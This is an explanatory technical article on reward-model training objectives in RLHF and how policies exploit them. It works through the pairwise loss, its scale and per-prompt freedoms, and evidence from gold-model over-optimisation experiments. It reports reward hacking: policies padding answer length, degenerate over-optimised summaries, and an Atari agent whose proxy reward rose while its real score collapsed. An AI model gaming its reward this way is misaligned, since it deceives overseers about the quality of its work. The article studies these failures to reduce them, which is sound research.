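# Training objectives for reward models beyond the pairwise ranking loss, and their effect on reward hacking

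## How reward models learn from comparisons and how policies exploit them

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, a score meant to reflect how good the answer is. Language model developers use these scores to train a second model, the policy, to produce higher-scoring answers. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and it became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists it as one of three kinds of post-training, the training that follows a language model's initial training on a large body of text. The other two are fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. RLHF is used for qualities a program can't easily check, such as tone or how good a summary is.

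A reward model only approximates human judgement, and training a policy against it is partly a search for errors in that approximation. Most reward models are trained only with the pairwise ranking loss. Researchers have proposed many changes to this loss, some to rank answers more accurately and others to leave the policy fewer errors to exploit.

### Collecting comparisons

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, set out the pipeline that later work follows. They fine-tuned a language model on human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then showed labellers pairs of summaries of the same post and asked which was better. They trained a reward model to predict the labellers' choices and trained the summariser to score highly under it. People preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the human-written references 61% of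 the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was only fine-tuned on human summaries.

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to a general assistant, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors ranked four to nine answers to each prompt. Each ranking yields a set of pairwise comparisons, from 6 for four answers to 36 for nine.

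*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, gives two reasons for collecting comparisons. People often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, and qualities like politeness or creativity have no single correct answer to imitate. In one of the survey's examples, a user asks who the South African president is. One model answers "Jacob Zuma"; another names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions can change. The user prefers the second answer, but the data records only that choice, not whether the user made it because of the correct name, the caveat or the fuller sentence.

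The labels are also noisy. Ouyang and colleagues' labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so a reward model needs a loss that treats each label as fallible evidence of quality.

### The pairwise loss

The usual objective is based on a model of paired contests that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The model gives every item a positive strength $p$, and the probability that A beats B is A's share of their combined strength, $p_A/(p_A+p_B)$. An item three times as strong as its rival therefore has a 75% chance of winning.

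A neural network can output any number, including negative ones, so the derivation, which Lambert works through line by line, writes each strength as the exponential of a score, $p = e^{r}$. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r_A}$ gives

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B).$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Its input here is the score gap, which is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score.

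Training then follows the principle of maximum likelihood: choose the network's parameters so that the choices people actually made come out as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns a product of probabilities over the dataset into a sum, and flipping the sign turns something to maximise into something to minimise. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_c$ and rejected answer $y_r$, the pairwise loss is

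$$\mathcal{L}=-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the gap is 1, the probability is $\sigma(1)\approx 0.73$, and the loss is $-\log 0.73\approx 0.31$. If the labeller had picked the other answer, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. Equal scores give a loss of 0.69, and a gap of 3 in favour of the preferred answer gives a loss of 0.05.

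The pairwise ranking loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same loss as 2 and 1. Because the zero point is arbitrary, Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores after training so that the labellers' own demonstration answers averaged zero. Each ranking also produced many pairs, with the same answer appearing in several of them. When they shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, this repetition made the reward model overfit in a single pass. They solved this by putting all the pairs for a prompt into the same training step.

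### From a language model to a score

Developers usually start building a reward model from a pretrained language model, which converts the text so far into a hidden state, a long vector of numbers (4,096 of them in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA). In the language model, a final layer turns this vector into probabilities for the next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with a reward head, usually a single set of weights that reduces the vector to one number. The head typically uses the hidden state at the last token, which is computed from the prompt and the entire answer.

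The score is $r(x,y)=\eta^{\top}\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ is the hidden state and $\eta$ is the head's weight vector. Liu and colleagues note that the pairwise loss then amounts to logistic regression on the difference between two hidden states. In practice, training also changes the network beneath the head, so the features change along with the weights. The score can depend on any property of the text that the hidden state encodes, including its length, even if that property has no bearing on quality.

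Reward models can predict human preferences quite well. Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on four-fifths of their labellers and tested them on the rest. The models predicted the preferences of labellers in the training set with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6% accuracy, which is not far below the rate at which labellers agreed with each other.

### Optimising a policy against the score

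The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. This leaves the model's weights unchanged but changes the distribution of answers that reach the user. The standard measure of this change is the KL divergence. To compute it, one divides each answer's probability under the optimised policy by its probability under the starting model, takes the logarithm, and averages the result over the optimised policy's answers. It is zero when the two are identical. For best-of-n, Stiennon and colleagues give it as $\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}$, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so even a very large n keeps the policy fairly close to the starting model.

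Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in these experiments proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. After thousands of such steps the policy can end up a long way from its starting point. To hold it back, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the score:

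$$R(x,y)=r(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_0$ the starting model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Take an answer of 200 tokens, each of which the policy has made 10% more probable. The log ratio is about 19, and with $\beta$ = 0.04 the answer loses about 0.76 points.

Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto one way of answering, and it keeps the answers similar to those the reward model saw in training. The second reason implies that the scores are less reliable for answers unlike the training data. It is less clear how much the penalty helps. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* that it worked much like stopping training early, but warned that this could depend on their settings.

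### Reward hacking: the case of length

Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its score through features that do not improve its answers. Answer length is the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models with PPO on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, a dataset of long answers to open-ended questions, the average answer grew from 100 tokens to 230.

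To see how much of the higher score came from length, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bucket. Gains within buckets accounted for 2% of the total rise on WebGPT, 27% on a set of assistant dialogues, and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange. The WebGPT figure needs some caution because the answers had grown so much that few buckets held both old and new ones. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the WebGPT share was still only 15%.

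They then replaced the reward model with a rule that rewarded the policy for approaching a target length. Simulated judges (language models standing in for human raters) preferred this policy's WebGPT answers to the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% for the policy trained with the learned reward model.

PPO on length changed something besides length, so the judges did not necessarily prefer the length-only policy's answers for being long. Those answers averaged 118 tokens, whereas picking the longest of eight samples from the starting model gave 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty blocked easy ways of adding length, such as repetition, and so led the policy to write more descriptively. They also acknowledge that longer answers may be more informative and that the judges may have a length bias. The experiment does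 show that most of the score gain on WebGPT came from length, and that a learned reward model barely beat a rule that ignores content.

The length bias came from the reward model. On WebGPT, its scores correlated with answer length at 0.72, although the preference data only slightly favoured longer answers. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports the same strong correlation across 4,000 answers scored by a reward model for helpfulness and harmlessness, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) attributes length bias to spurious correlations in the training data. Stiennon and colleagues had seen signs of it in 2020. When people improved a summary by shortening it, their larger reward model preferred the improved version less than two-thirds of the time, compared with about 76% for human evaluators.

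### Over-optimisation

In the length case, the policy's answers are still better than the starting model's, but further optimisation can make true quality drop. Over-optimisation is the measured pattern in which the proxy score, the one being optimised, keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. Gao and colleagues treat it as an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

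Stiennon and colleagues observed over-optimisation with human judges. They trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty, and had labellers compare each policy's summaries with the reference summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Further optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference stayed high, and eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with human preferences. One over-optimised summary, of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics, begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ends in a plea for help. Summaries of quite different posts share the same misspellings and closing plea. The policy that wrote them had reached a KL divergence of about 250, compared with roughly 6 for best-of-1,000 sampling.

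Many papers use "reward hacking" and "over-optimisation" interchangeably, including *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), but it helps to distinguish them. Reward hacking refers to how a policy gains its score, and one can detect it by inspecting the policy's answers. Over-optimisation means that quality falls as the reward model's score rises. Detecting it requires an independent measure of quality, either from human raters or from a stronger "gold" reward model used in their place. A policy can pad its answers to gain score while other improvements keep overall quality rising, which is hacking without over-optimisation.

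### Why the training objective might matter

Errors in a reward model do not all do the same damage. Imagine that each score equals the answer's true quality plus an independent random error, both normally distributed around zero. Picking high-scoring answers then picks partly for quality and partly for lucky errors. Gao and colleagues show that the expected true quality of an answer with score $s$ is

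$$s\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}.$$

If quality and error have equal variances, an answer that scores 2 has an expected quality of 1, so quality still rises with the score. Errors of this kind can't produce the decline that Stiennon's labellers saw, so the damaging errors must have some other structure. An answer that scores too low is a missed opportunity, but optimisation pushes the policy towards answers that score far too high if it can reach them. A single family of such answers may be enough to cause the decline.

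A heavily optimised policy often writes answers unlike anything in the comparison data. Most of InstructGPT's comparisons, for example, came from models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning. Two reward models can rank those pairs equally well and still disagree about the optimised policy's answers. The labels don't determine which scores those answers get, so the scores depend on everything else that shapes the reward model, including the pretrained network, the optimiser and the training objective. Changing the loss or adding a term to it could therefore move overly high scores to text the policy is less likely to find, even if accuracy on held-out pairs doesn't change.

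Aouad and colleagues prove, in a simplified model, that the gain in true quality from $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$ grows no faster than roughly $\sqrt{\min\{\log M, K\}}$, however the reward model is fitted. When the number of comparisons is the limiting factor, doubling the gain requires going from $M$ comparisons to about $M^4$. But the proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of every other's, so comparing some answers gives no information about the others. Real reward models generalise from one answer to another through the hidden state, and changing the training objective can change how they generalise.

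## What the pairwise loss leaves undetermined

Because the pairwise loss depends only on score gaps, many different scoring functions achieve nearly the same loss on the training pairs. Some of the differences between these functions are harmless, but others introduce errors that a policy can exploit.

### How much each pair counts

Write $\Delta$ for the score gap, so that the loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma(\Delta)$. The derivative of the sigmoid is $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, and the chain rule gives

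$$\frac{d\mathcal{L}}{d\Delta}=-\frac{\sigma(\Delta)\,(1-\sigma(\Delta))}{\sigma(\Delta)}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta)).$$

For the network's parameters $\theta$, the gradient is therefore

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}=-(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\nabla_\theta\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

A training step on a pair widens its reward gap $\Delta$. The pair's weight in that step is $1-\sigma(\Delta)$, the probability that the model currently gives to the choice the labeller did not make.

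| Score gap | Loss | Weight in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| −5 | 5.01 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

The size of the step also depends on how strongly the gap responds to a change in the parameters. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that for the reward head this response equals the distance between the two answers' hidden states. A correct program and a copy with one logical error have hidden states that are close together, so the pair produces a small update even if the model ranks it wrongly. If two pairs have the same gap but the hidden states in one are ten times closer, a step on the head changes that pair's gap a hundred times less. This is because the distance enters once in the gradient and again when the new weights multiply the hidden states.

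For the rest of the network, Xie and colleagues have only an upper bound on the gradient, and it assumes that the hidden states vary smoothly with the parameters. But they also measured the gradients and found that, among pairs with nearly the same reward gap, the gradient grew with the distance between the two answers' hidden states. On RewardBench, a benchmark of preferred and rejected answers, the reasoning pairs had the closest hidden states and the weakest gradients of any category.

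### The scale of the scores

The pairwise loss falls towards zero as the gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses grows, but never reaches it. If a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, multiplying all its scores by ten lowers the loss without changing any ranking, so no finite scale is optimal.

In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) studied this situation for linear models on data that such a model can classify perfectly. Under plain gradient descent, the weights grow without limit, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so doubling their scale means squaring the number of steps. The direction of the weights converges to the one that makes the smallest gap in the data as large as possible for weights of a given size.

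A reward head on frozen hidden states is a linear model of this kind. Most reward model training departs from the theorem because it also changes the network beneath the head, so reward gaps can widen through hidden states with larger norms as well as through larger head weights. Soudry and colleagues also warn that adaptive optimisers such as Adam can lead to a different direction. But on pairs the model can separate, the final scale still depends more on the learning rate and stopping time than on people's judgments of the answers.

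Disagreement between labellers can determine the scale of the scores. If a fraction $q$ of labellers prefer answer A to answer B and the dataset contains all their votes, the loss is lowest when the score gap $\Delta$ satisfies $\sigma(\Delta)=q$, or $\Delta=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. A 73% majority gives a gap of about 1. With a single vote for A, $q$ is 1 and the best gap is infinite. Similar pairs with opposite labels also limit the gap, unless the network memorises each pair separately.

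Scale makes no difference to best-of-n sampling, which uses only the order of the scores. It does matter in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the exact solution to that problem:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities for the prompt add up to 1. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving $\beta$, so a developer can correct for a uniform change of scale by adjusting the penalty.

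An uneven scale is harder to correct. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5 and two answers start out equally likely. With a reward gap of 1, the optimal policy makes the better-scoring answer about 7 times as likely as the other. With a gap of 3, it makes it about 400 times as likely. If the reward model gives wider gaps on one kind of prompt, the policy moves much further on those prompts, whether or not the scores there are more trustworthy.

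### A free constant for every prompt

The pairwise loss depends only on the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to the scores of all answers to one prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could therefore score every answer to one question around 50 and every answer to another around −20 without increasing the loss.

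Adding a constant $C(x)$ to the reward doesn't change the exact optimum above. It multiplies both the exponential and $Z(x)$ by $e^{C(x)/\beta}$, so the policy stays the same. Best-of-n sampling is also unaffected, since it compares answers to the same prompt.

The per-prompt constants matter when a procedure compares scores across prompts. Suppose the scores of answers to the same prompt typically have a standard deviation of 1, while the constants vary between prompts with a standard deviation of 10. Dividing all scores in a mixed batch by their overall standard deviation shrinks the differences between answers to the same prompt about tenfold. Filtering a dataset by keeping every answer that scores above 3 would favor prompts with high constants as much as good answers.

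Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores by a single amount, which leaves these differences between prompts in place. According to Rafailov and colleagues, earlier work instead normalised the scores to average zero for each prompt. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) describes the same kind of shift as a way to stabilise training across prompts.

*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) points out a related problem with combining several reward models. Suppose a developer scores each answer with the lower of two models' scores, hoping to catch answers that one of them overrates. If the second model's constant for a prompt is 10 points higher, the lower score nearly always comes from the first model, and the second has almost no influence. The median has the same weakness, but the mean does not, because the models' constants average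 to another constant.

*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) observes that the pairwise model does not require both answers to have the same prompt. Comparisons across prompts would fix the prompts' constants relative to one another, but someone would have to make judgments such as whether a good poem is better than a good tax explanation.

### What a label leaves out

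*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that minimising the pairwise loss is equivalent to minimising the KL divergence between the observed labels and the model's predicted probabilities. When each pair has only one label, the observed probability of the chosen answer is 100%, so the loss treats that label as certain.

If every pair were equally contentious, the 73% agreement among Ouyang and colleagues' labellers would mean that about 84% of them chose the more popular answer in each pair, and the right reward gap would be about 1.65. On fresh labels for such pairs, a gap of 5 would give an average loss of 0.81, compared with 0.44 at the right gap, but on the one label each pair has in the training set, the gap of 5 gives the lower loss.

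Wrong labels also have a disproportionate effect. If the model correctly prefers one answer by 5 points but the label names the other, the pair's weight is 0.993, about 150 times that of a correctly labelled pair with the same gap. A large weight is desirable when the label is right and the model is wrong, but the loss cannot distinguish that case from a wrong label.

A label also does not record how much better the preferred answer was. Even with many votes per pair, the fitted gap would measure how reliably people choose one answer over the other, not the difference in quality. Nearly everyone might prefer an answer with a typo corrected, producing a large gap for a trivial improvement. A dangerous mistake that only experts notice might split the vote and produce a gap near zero.

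Some preferences do not fit any set of scores. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) works through an example with three answers. To illustrate with small numbers, suppose people prefer A to B 52.5% of the time, A to C also 52.5%, and B to C 62%. These percentages correspond to score gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5. But if A is 0.1 above B and B is 0.5 above C, A should be 0.6 above C, not 0.1. With equal numbers of each comparison, the pairwise loss gives scores of roughly 0.27 for A, 0.33 for B and 0 for C, which ranks B above A even though people prefer A to B.

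This result depends on how often each pair appears in the dataset. A overtakes B once A–B comparisons are more than twice as common as each of the others. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves more generally that whenever no Bradley-Terry model matches people's preferences exactly, the best-fitting scores depend on the distribution of answers that people compared. Collecting more data from the same source does not remove this dependence.

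This is a problem for reinforcement learning because the policy's answers change during training while the comparisons stay fixed. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that a reward model fitted to the starting policy's answers gives an inconsistent estimate for the updated policy. Even with unlimited comparisons of the old answers, the reward model's parameters would not converge to the values that suit the new ones.

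### Features that only correlate with preference

The reward head's update points along the difference between the two hidden states, so any feature, such as length, tone or formatting, that tends to differ between preferred and rejected answers gains weight. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Apologies may well have accompanied better answers in the training data, but a policy can easily add one to a bad answer.

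The gradient of the pairwise loss can make such shortcuts persist. Suppose length alone already gives a gap of 3 on a pair in which the longer answer is also the more accurate one. The pair's gradient weight has dropped from 0.5, its value at a gap of zero, to about 0.05, so the pair contributes a tenth as much to learning about accuracy. Pairs in which the shorter answer won have large weights and reduce the reward for length, but the dataset needs enough of them to correct the shortcut. If the longer answer were always the more accurate one in the data, further training on it could not separate length from accuracy.

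### Answers unlike the training data

A reward model can score any text, including text unlike anything in its preference data. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much the training data determines such scores. They pretrained five copies of the T5 language model from different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times on the same preference data. They did this for several tasks and model sizes.

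The 25 reward models for a task had very similar accuracy on held-out pairs. For Reddit summaries, the standard deviation was at most 0.8 percentage points at any model size. Yet when two models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they chose different ones more than half the time, for both summaries and assistant dialogues. Training a policy against one of the summary reward models made the reward models disagree more about the policy's answers, especially with a weak KL penalty. Reward models that shared a pretraining run agreed more, so pretraining evidently determines some of what the comparisons don't. Training on comparisons may also distort pretrained features that would have helped on unfamiliar text.

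This kind of disagreement matters because rare errors can have large consequences while barely changing the pairwise loss. Suppose a starting model produces a certain kind of bad answer once in 10,000 tries, and the reward model scores it 10 while scoring everything else 0. If both answers in each comparison come from the starting model, about one pair in 5,000 contains such an answer. Ranking all those pairs wrongly raises the average loss by only 0.002 and lowers accuracy by 0.02 percentage points, changes far too small to detect with a normal test set.

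With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the bad answer by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and so gives that answer 69% of the time. The KL divergence is about 5.7, slightly less than for best-of-1,000 sampling. A reward model can thus have a very low average error on its training distribution and still produce a terrible policy with only moderate optimisation. Changing the shape of the loss does not rule this out if the loss is still an average over the same comparisons. Preventing it requires either including such answers in the comparisons or keeping their scores down some other way.

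*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) reports a similar failure in reinforcement learning on an Atari game. When a new agent was trained from scratch using a frozen, fully trained reward model, its score under the reward model kept rising while its actual game score collapsed.

### Heavy-tailed errors and the KL penalty

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the KL penalty can fail completely as a safeguard if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows.

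Their theorem concerns a starting model whose scores have a heavy upper tail. It states that policies can achieve arbitrarily high average scores while keeping their KL divergence from the starting model arbitrarily small. The proof constructs such policies. For example, suppose the chance of a score above $t$ is $t^{-3}$. The new policy raises that chance to $10/t$ and otherwise behaves like the starting model, which adds at least 10 points to the average score. The KL divergence is about 0.15 for $t=1{,}000$ and only about 0.0024 for $t=100{,}000$. If the tail were exponential, with a chance of $e^{-t}$, the same gain would require a KL divergence of about 10 however large $t$ was.

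If the heavy tail comes from errors and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy is hardly better than the starting model. It answers normally almost all the time and very occasionally produces text with an extremely high score. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart". They also prove that if quality and error are independent and both light-tailed, and quality has no upper limit, then relaxing the penalty makes the optimal policy's expected quality grow without bound.

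They examined two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, to find out which case is realistic. The larger model's scores for 16,000 answers from a Llama chat model looked approximately normal, with no sign of a heavy tail. Its scores for random strings of tokens were more ambiguous. A search for adversarial inputs found strings with higher scores, but these were so improbable that using the best of them 1% of the time would produce a KL divergence of about 13 and raise the average score by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of possible inputs, so worse ones may exist.

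Kwa and colleagues think over-optimisation still happens with light-tailed errors because the errors depend on quality, which breaks the assumption behind their reassuring result. In one of their examples, the reward model scores very good and very bad answers exactly right but makes random errors on mediocre ones. These errors have light tails and average zero at every level of quality. Selecting for extreme scores still picks out mediocre answers whose errors happen to inflate their scores, so quality stalls.

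The results support designing the loss to keep scores bounded, or at least light-tailed, which rules out the catastrophic case. Bounding has a drawback when the true stakes are heavy-tailed. For example, a trading agent rewarded on clipped profits has no incentive to keep large losses from becoming enormous. Bounding also doesn't change the relationship between error and quality, and if it preserves the order of the scores, best-of-n sampling selects the same answers as before.

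The theorem shows only that bad policies exist, not that PPO finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that the score and the KL divergence would both keep growing during training. The theorem also does not show that the pairwise loss produces heavy-tailed errors, or that any alternative avoids them.

The table matches each gap to the main kinds of change that researchers have proposed.

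| What the pairwise loss leaves open | Kinds of remedy |
|---|---|
| Overall scale of the scores | Penalties on score size, bounded scores, regression on ratings |
| A separate constant for each prompt | Penalties that centre the scores, normalisation for each prompt |
| Reliability of each label | Label smoothing, several votes per pair |
| Strength of each preference | Margins, graded labels, regression on ratings |
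| Weak updates for answers with similar hidden states | Rescaling each pair's loss by the distance |
| Whether a feature causes or only accompanies preference | Invariance terms, separate modelling of length and style |
| Scores for unfamiliar answers | Auxiliary losses, uncertainty estimates, comparisons of the policy's own answers |

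## How resistance to hacking is measured

Ranking accuracy on held-out pairs is easy to measure, but it involves no optimisation, so it can't show whether a policy would exploit the reward model's errors. Evidence about hacking has to come from a policy optimised against the reward model, and how informative that evidence is depends on how far the optimisation went and on who or what judged the answers.

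### The gold-model experiment

Stiennon and colleagues used human labellers for every point on their over-optimisation curve, which costs too much for most comparisons of training objectives. Gao and colleagues replaced the labellers with a large reward model and treated its scores as the truth. The experiment has five steps:

1. Take a strong reward model as the gold model. Theirs was InstructGPT's, with 6 billion parameters.
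2. Have the starting policy write pairs of answers, and label each pair with the gold model. They labelled 100,000 pairs, always preferring the answer with the higher gold score, and held out a tenth for testing.
3. Train proxy reward models on these labels. Their proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters and learned only which answer won, never the gold score itself.
4. Optimise the policy against a proxy, with best-of-n sampling or PPO, and increase the pressure gradually.
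5. At each level of pressure, score the policy's answers with both models and plot both scores against the KL divergence from the starting policy.

The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell.

Stiennon and colleagues' formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling has a short derivation. Let $u$ be the share of the starting model's answers that a given answer outscores. For a random answer, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. For the best of n, its density is $n u^{n-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ is $-1/n$. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of that density:

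$$\mathrm{KL}=\log n+(n-1)\cdot\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\Big)=\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}.$$

For n = 405, $\log n$ is 6.00 and the fraction $(n-1)/n$ is almost 1, so the KL divergence is about 5.0. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) varied n from 1 to 405 in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* to cover KL divergences from 0 to 5. Each further unit of KL requires nearly three times as many samples, so even the 8,192 answers per prompt that Aouad and colleagues drew only reach a KL of about 8.

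### The shape of the curves

Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score as a function of $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The coefficients differ between the two methods, and this $\beta$ is not the strength of the KL penalty. Roughly, $\alpha$ measures how much true quality the policy gains per unit of distance, and $\beta$ measures how strongly over-optimisation reduces that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL. Halving $\beta$ doubles the height of the peak and quadruples the KL at which it occurs. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and declines more slowly.

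"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" bases its best-of-n formula on data up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero KL divergence and probably fails when the divergence is very small.

Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods, while $\alpha$ for reinforcement learning hardly changed. Gao and colleagues associate $\alpha$ with noise-like errors and $\beta$ mostly with errors on out-of-distribution answers. If they are right, a training objective that reduces hacking should lower $\beta$. An objective that only improves the ranking of familiar answers might raise $\alpha$ without preventing the later decline.

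*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train a policy directly on comparisons, with GPT-4's win rates in place of gold scores. The rise and fall therefore also occurs in experiments without gold reward models. The exact formula is less certain, because a quadratic in $d$ fitted those win rates about as well.

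KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. PPO reached the same gold score at a much higher KL than best-of-n, partly because a policy can change in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. Comparisons between training objectives should therefore use the same optimisation method.

### What a gold model can miss

The gold model is itself a reward model, and its errors may resemble the proxy's. In *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter gold model fine-tuned on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, and trained their proxies on a sample of it. Zhang and colleagues later used the same gold model. If the dataset's labels favour long answers, both the gold model and the proxy can learn that preference, and a policy that pads its answers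 will score well on both.

Gao and colleagues' labels were also free of noise, which makes them a weak test of objectives designed to cope with mistaken labels. Aouad and colleagues ran the experiment with and without label noise, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. In the noisy version, they sampled each label from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which changed 33.6% of the labels.

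When the number of comparisons $M$ rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak of the gold curve grew roughly with $\sqrt{\log M}$, as the paper's theory predicts. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, this form explained 99.2% of the variation, growth with $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and growth proportional to $M$ explained 57.1%. On the fitted curve, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons raises the peak slightly less than going from 600 to 6,000, so a better objective might help as much as a great deal of extra data.

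The peak gold score is an optimistic summary because a developer without a gold model doesn't know where to stop. Aouad and colleagues found the peak by checking the gold score at every n. Two reward models with equally high peaks can also differ a lot in how much quality the policy loses past the peak.

### The score-scale confound

When a policy is trained with a KL penalty, a reward model can seem resistant to hacking just because its scores are small. Halving every score is equivalent to doubling the penalty, so a training objective that shrinks the scores also keeps the policy closer to its starting point.

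Suppose two training objectives produce reward models that rank all answers identically, but the first model's scores for the starting policy's answers have a standard deviation of 1 and the second's have a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, the optimal policy under a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ has a KL divergence of $s^2/(2\beta^2)$ from the starting policy. With $\beta=0.25$, that is 8 for the first model and 2 for the second. If true quality peaks at a KL of 4, the first policy is well past the peak and the second hasn't reached it. An experimenter who looked only at the final policies would conclude that the second objective prevents hacking, even though raising $\beta$ to 0.5 for the first model would produce the same policy as the second.

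This is a serious problem when evaluating label smoothing, bounded scores and penalties on score size, because all three can change the scale of the scores. An experimenter can avoid it by plotting gold scores against KL for each reward model, rescaling the reward models' scores to have the same standard deviation on a common set of answers, or tuning the KL penalty separately for each model. Comparing reward models at the same n in best-of-n sampling also avoids the problem.

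Aouad and colleagues drew the whole curve with little compute. They applied the exact solution for the optimal policy to the 8,192 sampled answers for each prompt, so they could compute the average gold score and the KL divergence exactly on that pool. Varying the strength of the KL penalty traces the curve, and rescaling the reward only moves points along it. The method can't reach answers outside the pool, whereas PPO can train a policy to write text that the starting model would almost never produce.

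The confound hardly affects Gao and colleagues' own curves, because they set the KL penalty to zero in most of their reinforcement learning runs and used Adam, an optimiser that is largely insensitive to a uniform rescaling of the loss.

### Accuracy benchmarks

Most papers on reward models report accuracy on public benchmarks, which require no policy training. *RewardBench* (2024) was the first widely used one. It consists of prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with one preferred and one rejected answer. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the preferred answer higher, so random guessing yields 50% accuracy.

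If a strong language model wrote the preferred answers and a weak one wrote the rejected answers, a reward model can pick the preferred answers by recognising the strong model's style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) therefore used GPT-4o to write both answers in most pairs, with an error in one of them. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct sentence saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. It gave 4.47 to the same sentence with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", and 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong sentence.

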